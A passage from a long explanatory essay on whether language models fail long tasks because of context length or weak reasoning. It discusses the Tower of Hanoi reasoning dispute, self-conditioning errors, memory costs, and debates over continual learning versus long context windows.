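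New versions are not always better, either. In the same test, GLM 4.6 was about 4 points less accurate than GLM 4.5, and it invented answers to 9 percent of the trick questions, compared with 2 percent for GLM 4.5.

The two Qwen models are the most useful to compare because they are about the same size and did about equally well on short GraphWalks problems. By 128,000 tokens, the older model had lost almost two thirds of its score, while the newer one had lost nothing. Longer inputs therefore did not inevitably lower scores on this task.

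The table doesn't show what made the difference, because Qwen3.5 had both new training and a hybrid attention design. It also calls for some caution, since all the Qwen3.5 models in the same set of results scored zero on MRCR even at 8,000 tokens, probably due to a format problem.

### A gap in training or a defect of the architecture?

Amodei's explanation predicts that a model will do better on long texts if its developer trains it on more of them and leaves the architecture alone. ProLong comes close to testing this. Researchers at Princeton built it from Llama 3 8B by training it further on long texts, and its design is nearly the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results at 128,000 tokens for the versions tuned to follow instructions, with the LEAPS scores again in standard deviations from the mean:

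| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | ProLong 8B | Simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, percent | 72.5 | 92.0 | not given |
| Pattern learning | −1.16 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| State tracking | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

ProLong's training evidently improved recall a lot. Its pattern-learning score also rose sharply, but only to chance level, and state tracking hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in their short-text training and in how their developers tuned them. But it suggests that "degradation" covers at least two problems, only one of which improves much with training on more long texts.

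Sudden collapses fit the training explanation best. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report that Qwen2.5-7B's reading-comprehension score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 as texts grew from 40 to 50 percent of a 128,000-token window. These texts were well beyond the longest its developers had trained it on, which were about 32,000 tokens. But the study is weak evidence for a precise threshold, because Wang and colleagues tested a single small model, took their short and long texts from different datasets, and searched for the threshold only between 30 and 60 percent of the window.

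Those who blame the architecture can cite the theorems on softmax and fixed depth, and the fact that state tracking declined in every model in LEAPS. If they are right, training on longer texts will only move the point at which models fail.

But the theorems don't rule out much at current lengths, and at 128,000 tokens the commercial models still scored well above chance while the open ones did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their designs to show whether this difference comes from training, architecture or better use of written-out reasoning.

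LEAPS also includes models that share an architecture and most of their training. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B, which was trained only to predict text, scored −0.20 on state tracking at 128,000 tokens, somewhat better than guessing. The version its developers then trained to reason scored −0.93, largely because it ran out of room before giving an answer. The architecture cannot account for that difference. A defect in the architecture may limit both versions, but the second also needs better training in how to use its reasoning on a long text.

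## How can a length failure be told apart from a reasoning failure?

A model may get a long task wrong because of its length, because the problem was too hard at any length, or because it had so many steps that a mistake somewhere was almost certain. A user can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and asking again.

### Five tests

1. **Count the tokens and check the stop code.** If the input and answer together exceed the window, or the answer stopped at an output limit, the failure says little about the model's reasoning. If everything fitted, the cause lies elsewhere.
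2. **Send only the evidence that the question needs.** If the model still fails, the problem is probably too hard for it. If it succeeds, the rest of the text was causing trouble, though the user has now also done the searching for it.
3. **Pad a short problem with irrelevant text.** A drop in accuracy means that length alone does harm, as Du and colleagues found even when models could recite the facts. If accuracy holds up, the difficulty comes from what the original text contained, such as passages that resemble the right ones.
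4. **Raise the output limit.** If accuracy improves, the model needed more room. If its answers simply run on to the new limit, it is probably going round in circles.
5. **Allow code, or split the task into steps.** Success with code suggests that the model has a correct method but can't carry it out reliably in text. Success with splitting is harder to interpret, because splitting shortens the context and also gives each call less to do.

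Each test needs several runs, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it is right in eight of ten runs with a short prompt and five of ten with a long one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The novelist can try this on her question about the forged will, which the model answered with two characters missing. (The results here are invented.) Her manuscript takes up 753,000 of the million tokens and the stop code is normal, so the manuscript fit and the answer wasn't cut off. Given only the five relevant chapters, the model names everyone in all ten runs. When she pads those chapters with cookery books to 753,000 tokens, it still succeeds in nine runs out of ten. With the real manuscript it succeeds in only three, and raising the limit on its reasoning makes no difference. Finally, she has it go through the book chapter by chapter, write down who learns of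 the will, and answer from those notes, and it succeeds in nine.

This is degradation within the window. The model can combine the remarks, and length alone has little effect on its performance, but it misses some of the remarks among the book's other scenes about letters and inheritances. Working chapter by chapter helps her, but a two-million-token window would not. If the model had also failed when given only the five chapters, she would have had good reason to call the problem a reasoning failure.

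### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping involves swapping two rows of pieces, Blocks World restacking blocks, and River Crossing taking pairs of people across in a small boat without breaking the rules about who may be left together.

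The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude and the DeepSeek models had a budget of 64,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. The researchers took 25 samples for each puzzle size and had a program check every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disk doubles the length and adds one move, because the solver must move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero.

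Two other results suggested that length alone didn't explain the collapse. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of budget left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help much, and they still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

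### The reply and its errors

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. He argued that the experiment had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning, citing someone else's replication in which a model cut short its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

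Lawsen originally assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which models don't do on large puzzles. Under that assumption, the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves, and a budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at six or seven disks. This was close to where the models failed, so the calculation seemed to explain the collapse. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the assumption and a mistake in the number of tokens per move.

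In the revised version, a move takes about 10 tokens and a model writes the list once. That gives the following figures:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5 percent |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4 percent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16 percent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64 percent |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128 percent |

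At eight disks, a model could write out the full solution 25 times before reaching the limit. The collapse came four or five disks too early for the limit to explain it. Lawsen more or less concedes this and suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

A length limit may explain some of the unfinished lists, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, only 400 or 500 tokens into the list. With ten disks, it typically came within about the first 100 moves.

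The collapse also doesn't look like the result of a small, constant risk of error at each move. If that risk produced the first error after 40 to 50 moves on average, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude nearly always solved it. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the size of the whole puzzle evidently affected how well it handled the opening moves.

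When asked for a program, the models could produce a correct method for a puzzle they could not work through by hand. This evidence is limited. Lawsen says that he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the code. I would put more weight on the code if the puzzle were new. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is beside the point, just as software that can integrate doesn't help a teacher find out whether a student can.

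He was right about River Crossing, though. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the original experiment counted failures on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, as well as Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings. Neither the context window nor the impossible puzzles can explain failures that start at three pairs.

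### What the replications found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) kept every answer short by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns with a shared memory did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

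Gemini did much better on River Crossing, solving puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats. The large puzzles are easier than they sound because the boat has four seats, so two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without anyone leaving a partner. But this method takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, so a long list of moves was not an obstacle in itself. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles that had defeated the models in Apple's experiment, so not all reasoning models share that failure.

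Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, checked for truncation directly. They gave versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, but accuracy still collapsed by eight disks. They then had two of the models make each move through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to track the disks, yet they failed on smaller puzzles than before, often getting stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their results are weak evidence of a difference between the two formats, but they do show that truncation didn't cause the initial collapse.

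Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to the fifth or sixth level, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. The Tower of Hanoi was among the puzzles on which models got furthest. The improvement in newer models weakens the claim of a fundamental barrier, although no model in the test avoided collapse altogether.

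Code also helps newer models on a less familiar task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 became less accurate as the circuits got deeper. When they could run code, they solved 50 and 49 of the 50 problems at a depth of 127, and did nearly as well at 255.

On this evidence, the models failed the eight-disk puzzle in execution. They had room for the answer and could state a correct method, but they couldn't follow it for all 255 moves. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out a method as well as finding one.

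### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no strategy or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for fewer than 15 turns in half of its runs.

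If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln s / ln p

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. A gain that would hardly be visible on an ordinary benchmark lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

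The models' error rate rose as the turns went by, and Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because the context was longer or because it now contained mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. If all of these were correct, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length. If the drop grew as they added errors, the errors were also a cause.

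Both explanations were partly right. With no errors in the history, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Even those large models did worse as the number of errors in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

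Training models to reason fixed self-conditioning, while making them larger did not. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped models without such reasoning, whereas a larger window would only have kept more of the mistakes.

Self-conditioning might explain why the models in Su and colleagues' experiment did worse with the tool, since each new prompt contained all of their earlier moves. Nobody has tested this by clearing the history. Self-conditioning can't fully explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and its two copies also got stuck in loops.

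Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These figures don't carry over directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, but each disk move depends on the one before.

### A million moves without an error

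In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. Writing the solution in one answer would take about 10.5 million tokens, so a token limit rules out a single pass. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and called it separately for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

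The system's success can't be credited to short contexts alone, because it also used voting and filtering. For each move, it collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because about one in ten long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand short ones.

The arithmetic shows how much the voting mattered. With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If k is the lead an answer needs, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

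pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. With k = 2, the run would succeed only about a third of the time. These figures assume errors are independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds.

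The short contexts probably contributed. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas in Apple's experiment it seems to have risen. At one error per thousand moves, even without voting, the model would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77 percent of the time. Splitting the task also made voting practical, since two complete solutions of a million moves would almost never match exactly.

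But Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked in short steps, and it failed at eight disks. The main difference may be the strategy. One simple rule for the Tower of Hanoi needs only the current position and the last move. The solver moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction every other turn, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The recursive method that Apple's researchers supplied is shorter to state but requires the solver to remember which part of the problem it is in. A fair test of context length would give both versions the same rule and no voting, and change only whether the earlier moves stay in the prompt.

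### Doubling the limit

Reasoning models can also do worse when they write more. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026) trained small models with different penalties for long answers. In most cases, accuracy rose with average answer length, peaked, then levelled off or fell. For example, one version of Qwen3-4B solved 24.7 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a version that used over 12,000 solved 19.5 percent.

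The long answers might have hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. To check, Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit to 64,000 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The decline stayed the same, and roughly the same share of answers was cut off, so most of the answers that had run past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000. Doubling the limit made little difference, though truncation may still have affected some answers.

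Sampling many answers to each problem led to a better explanation. The most common answer kept improving as the reasoning got longer, but individual answers strayed from it more often. Choosing the most common answer would recover some of that loss, as voting did for the million moves. The check covers only one very small model and the length of its reasoning, not the length of the documents it reads.

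### Where the label fits

The term "context limit" is accurate when the text or the answer doesn't fit, as with a 13-disk puzzle on a budget of 64,000 tokens or the novelist's manuscript in a window of 200,000. Degradation within the window is also a length failure if padding a short problem is enough to cause it, but it isn't a limit in the same sense, because more room doesn't help.

People who defend scaling have been too ready to call the Tower of Hanoi result a length failure. At eight disks the models had used only a small part of their token budget, so sceptics who call that explanation an excuse are right about that case. Self-conditioning isn't a length failure either, because it depends on what is in the context and can appear long before the window is full.

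Critics have sometimes mistaken length failures for reasoning failures. Failing a puzzle that is too long for the token budget is not evidence of poor reasoning, and failing one of the impossible River Crossing puzzles is not evidence of either kind of failure. The same mistake is easy to make with long-document benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.4 mostly failed to find Jain and Velingker's alphabetical run because it ran out of room to write, not because it couldn't search.

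## Can a long context replace learning over months?

Suppose the novelist hires a human assistant. In his first week he has to ask which odd spellings are deliberate, but by the sixth month he knows which cuts she will hate before he suggests them. A model with a large enough window could keep every conversation from those six months, but many critics doubt that keeping a record is the same as getting better at the job. They think the underlying problem is the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, and that a larger window only postpones it.

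### The critics' case

Patel made this case in June 2025, in an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write. He was impressed that the models' work rated five out of ten, but he found no way to help them improve. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about the audience and his taste. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes advice for the next one. That student then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice.

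Patel granted that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Compacting a session into a summary preserved too little. Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out earlier because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on AI companies' spending. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He accepts that teaching common tools once is efficient, but thinks most jobs depend on skills too specific to one workplace to be taught that way. A biologist had told him that her work involved deciding whether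 dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory, each with its own way of preparing slides.

The argument from spending is weaker than the one from local skills. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic builds practice environments for variety, not to cover every skill. The variety is meant to help models generalise, much as GPT-2 generalised better than GPT-1 because it trained on a broad sample of the web.

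Steve Newman, a software engineer, made a related objection when GPT-4 was new, in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*. Some of it is out of date, such as his complaint that a model couldn't delete anything from its context, which harnesses now do routinely. His best example still applies. A man whose cable box has died arranges to be at home for the technician, and remembers that the last technician had trouble parking. He didn't search for that memory and wouldn't have known to. Newman doubted that a database search could match this, and thought long-term memory would have to be part of the model's architecture and training, as attention is.

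The example is a better argument against notes than against long contexts. When the earlier visit is in the context window, attention compares it with the current text even if nobody thinks to search for it, whereas an agent that has the visit in a file must first open the file.

A 2025 forum comment argued that the early sceptics had been judged wrong too soon, because models still had nothing like human long-term memory. Around 2021, these sceptics admired GPT-3 but expected its short context to remain a bottleneck. They seemed to be wrong when context windows reached 100,000 and then 200,000 tokens.

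### What six months would take

In February 2026, Amodei replied to Patel that models may not need to learn the way employees do. He said that training gives them broader knowledge than any person has, and that their in-context learning is similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought these two things "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two, and gave longer contexts as one way to do it.

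Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that few other jobs have a written record as complete as a codebase. When Patel asked about his video editors, Amodei said that a model could study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and ask the staff questions. This would recover some of what the editors know, but the history shows which cuts they made, not always why they made them.

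At 200 words a minute, the 750,000 words in a million tokens take 62.5 hours, or about eight working days, so Amodei was right to speak of days. Six months with 125 working days come to

125 days × 8 hours × 60 minutes × 200 words = 12 million words ≈ 16 million tokens

Epoch AI uses a different method and gets a similar rate of roughly 100,000 tokens a day, compared with 128,000 in the calculation above. It allows 30,000 tokens for reading and 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech.

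Screenshots take up far more room than text. Epoch AI assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour, and 10 billion cover eight months of recording around the clock. Recording 125 eight-hour days would take 1.8 billion tokens.

The table shows how much memory these records would need in two of the models discussed earlier, if their windows were long enough. It also includes an agent that keeps only 10,000 tokens of notes a day.

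| Record of six months' work | Tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 0.33 MB per token | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 890 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1.25 million | 0.4 TB | 1 GB |
| All words, at 200 a minute | 16 million | 5.2 TB | 14 GB |
| Two screenshots a second | 1.8 billion | 590 TB | 1.6 TB |

A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which data centres began to use widely in 2025, has about 14 TB of fast memory. It could hold Llama and the caches for two six-month conversations with it. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra rack has about 147 TB, enough for 28 such conversations. With DeepSeek's design, a single 80 GB chip could hold several six-month caches. Limited memory is therefore no longer a convincing reason to think a model couldn't keep six months of text, although six months of screenshots would still be a problem for a model like Llama.

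The estimate leaves out the cost of computation. Reading the whole record once would cost $64 at Claude Opus 5.5's rates, and each further request would cost $3.20 with prompt caching. At 100 requests a day, the input alone would cost $320 a day, which is in the range of a human salary. These prices assume that Anthropic would charge the same rate per token at 16 times its present maximum context length.

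It also doesn't show whether a model could learn much from such a record. Developers have hardly any coherent training texts of 16 million tokens, and the models in LEAPS got no better at spotting patterns as the number of examples grew. Some of the assistant's knowledge also comes from things no one writes down, such as the novelist's tone of voice when she says a chapter is fine.

In another respect, the estimate is too high. NVIDIA notes that people who attended a machine learning lecture years ago have probably forgotten the lecturer's first word but kept the intuition. The assistant doesn't remember all 12 million words either, only what he learned from them, which should take much less space.

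### Keeping the lessons instead of the words

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the critics have mistaken a systems problem for a missing algorithm. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the publication Transformer, quotes him calling continual learning a distraction that researchers find irresistible. He predicts that scaling up whole systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", but the article gives no experimental evidence for this.

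*When Memories Get Good* describes a possible system in which the model writes two kinds of notes after each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the context permanently. Longer documentation goes into files that the model opens when needed. If half of a million-token window is free for memories, and the model does ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes, shortens them and continues the work.

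Present models write mediocre notes, according to the essay, because the task is hard. A model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, and how that copy would interpret a short reminder. The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning in which the score depends on the next copy:

1. The model completes a task and writes its notes.
2. A new copy, with those notes in its context, attempts other tasks. Most resemble the first one, and some are unrelated.
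3. The reward rises with the new copy's results and falls with the length of the notes.

The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore a note. According to the essay, Kimi K2.5 brings up its stored memories even when they are irrelevant to the conversation.

This plan is plausible because it needs no new kind of model, but the essay admits that it is an untested sketch and that notes don't make a model more capable in general. It leaves general improvement to the next model release. Patel's saxophone example is an objection to the whole idea. Written advice works for a fact such as "the client prefers German", but much less well for a skill that consists of thousands of small adjustments.

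Epoch AI suggests ways for a model to retain more than a summary would. The model could use idle hours to review its recent work and connect it with what it already has on file. It could also store what it learned in a trained key-value cache. *Cartridges* (2025), by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, tested something close to the cache idea. The researchers had a model generate practice conversations about a long document, then used them to train a small cache that replaces the document. Answers were about as good as with the full document in the context, and the cache used 38.6 times less memory. The same reduction would shrink the six-month record in Llama's format from 5.2 TB to about 136 GB. But the experiment used documents, which are more consistent than a record of months of work, where an employer's new instructions contradict old ones every few weeks.

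### Is learning in context as good as training?

Experiments show that in-context learning is not simply a weaker version of training, so a long context window is not necessarily a poor substitute for training.

In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts, either in the context or through training, and then asked questions that required a further step, such as reversing a relation. Given the same facts, models often drew such conclusions more flexibly from the context than from training. For example, models that can name Tom Cruise's mother often fail to name her son, but they usually succeed when the sentence about her is in the context. Training worked better when the researchers first had a model spell out the facts' implications in context and added them to the training data.

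When there are many examples of a task, training a model on them can work better than putting them in its context. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put up to thousands of labelled examples in models' contexts, such as customers' questions to a bank sorted into 77 types. Accuracy kept rising as they added examples. Training needed more examples to work well, but with enough of them it could be more accurate.

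They also found that the gain didn't depend on the model reading all the examples together. The results were nearly as good when each example could attend only to a small group of others. The model seems to have looked up similar cases and copied their labels, which is useful but different from forming an understanding that deepens over months.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that any window would be long enough for that kind of understanding. He imagines a model whose training data never mentions linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, but whose context contains the best textbooks on it. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on other ideas. A student masters these in order, and her brain changes as she does. The model's weights stay fixed,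 so for each new token it has to work through the whole chain of ideas again, in no more consecutive steps than it has layers.

Critics of this argument reply that a model can write out explanations as it works. Once it has written down what a matrix does, later steps can build on that explanation, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch.

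Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and it would be expensive, because a developer would have to remove every trace of linear algebra from trillions of tokens of training data. Among the results described earlier, Gemini's translations from Kalamang are the closest to a test, but the model had already learned about verbs and suffixes in training, so it had few new concepts to learn. The result suggests that a context can teach new facts within a familiar subject, and learning such facts is a large part of most jobs, but it is little evidence that a context can teach a new science.

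### Changing the weights during use

One alternative to a long context is to keep training the model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in small networks more than 35 years ago. A network stores many skills in the same weights. When it trains on something new, each update reduces the error on the new material, but nothing stops the update from damaging older skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes catastrophic forgetting as the field's original problem.

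Developers can mix old training data with the new, or leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The most common method of the second kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the thin side is 16, the addition contains about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for changing a recipe but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

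The distinction between context and weights is less sharp than the dispute suggests. Kimi Delta Attention updates its table W with the delta rule. Apart from the fading, each update is one step of gradient descent on the error ½|v − Wk|², with step size β. Models with this kind of attention therefore already do a simple kind of training during use, though the table is small and starts empty in each conversation.

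Several research projects extend this idea. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, also from Google, updates some layers quickly and others slowly, so that new information is less likely to overwrite the old.

Test-Time Training End-to-End (TTT-E2E) goes further and updates part of the main model. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a version with 3 billion parameters. The model attends only to a window of recent tokens, but as it reads, it also trains on the text by predicting each next token, so earlier passages can still influence it through the changed weights. Its developers trained the starting weights so that these updates would help.

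Tandon, Dalal and colleagues report that, up to 128,000 tokens, longer contexts improved this model's predictions as much as they improved a full-attention model's, and that at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention model. But the full-attention model was far better at finding a hidden fact, as one would expect, because this model compresses what it reads. Its memory is more like the assistant's than the cache is, and it also forgets things as the assistant does.

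These systems are still small. Google's Nested Learning models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and tests showed that they forgot less, but not that they could learn new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still have to prepare the data for them. A model that learned the way an employee does would have to select for itself which experiences to learn from.

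*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could store new information in its weights instead of its context. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote a passage as study notes, trained on them, and answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 33.5 percent correctly when trained on the original text, and 47 percent when trained on its own notes after reinforcement learning had taught it to write better ones. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

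Researchers disagree about how serious the remaining problems are. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and his team's best-known experiments are about a different problem, networks losing the ability to learn anything new. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that models may be able to learn in their weights sooner than most people assume.

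Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that models and people differ in degree. He said people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but are improving on both counts. He thought that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

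Keeping weights fixed also has practical advantages. A model that learned from every chat could learn abusive behavior from hostile users. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid if the model kept learning. A company with its own version of the weights might have to repeat its training whenever the developer released a new model, whereas it could move a folder of notes to the new model.

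Forecasts differ by only a few years. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. By December, he expected early versions within a year and human-level learning in another 5 to 10 years. An author of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research. In February 2026, Amodei guessed one to three years for Patel's video editor example, with about 50 percent confidence.

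### What longer tasks show about memory

We can also judge the critics by whether progress stalled where they said it would. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

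That is at least a 270-fold increase since March 2023. Context windows grew about 120-fold over the same period counting from GPT-4, but only eightfold counting from GPT-4 Turbo, which came out eight months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 make a better comparison because both had windows of 200,000 tokens. METR estimated their time horizons at 60 and 320 minutes, respectively. It later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 percent, but the gain is still large after that correction.

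So the advertised window wasn't what limited those models on METR's tasks. One reply to the 2025 forum comment went further, arguing that if long tasks require using a long context well, models must be getting better at it. Another commenter objected that many long tasks are chains of short steps, each needing only the result of the previous one. A model gets better at these by making fewer mistakes. One of METR's hour-long tasks, for example, was to write a decoder from sample files that could all fit in the window.

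The arithmetic supports this objection. At 200 words a minute, 16 hours of human work come to about 256,000 tokens, or a quarter of a current context window. The six months in Patel's example are 1,000 working hours, more than 60 times as many. Byrnes adds that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new.

The tasks leave out familiarity with a codebase, and METR's own work gives some idea of how much that matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a handful of problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. A time horizon based on people new to the code therefore treats as long a task that an experienced colleague might finish in a morning. Patel also cited a study in which experienced developers, working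 on code they knew well, were about 20 percent less productive with AI tools. The study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but months of experience should matter most in work on familiar code.

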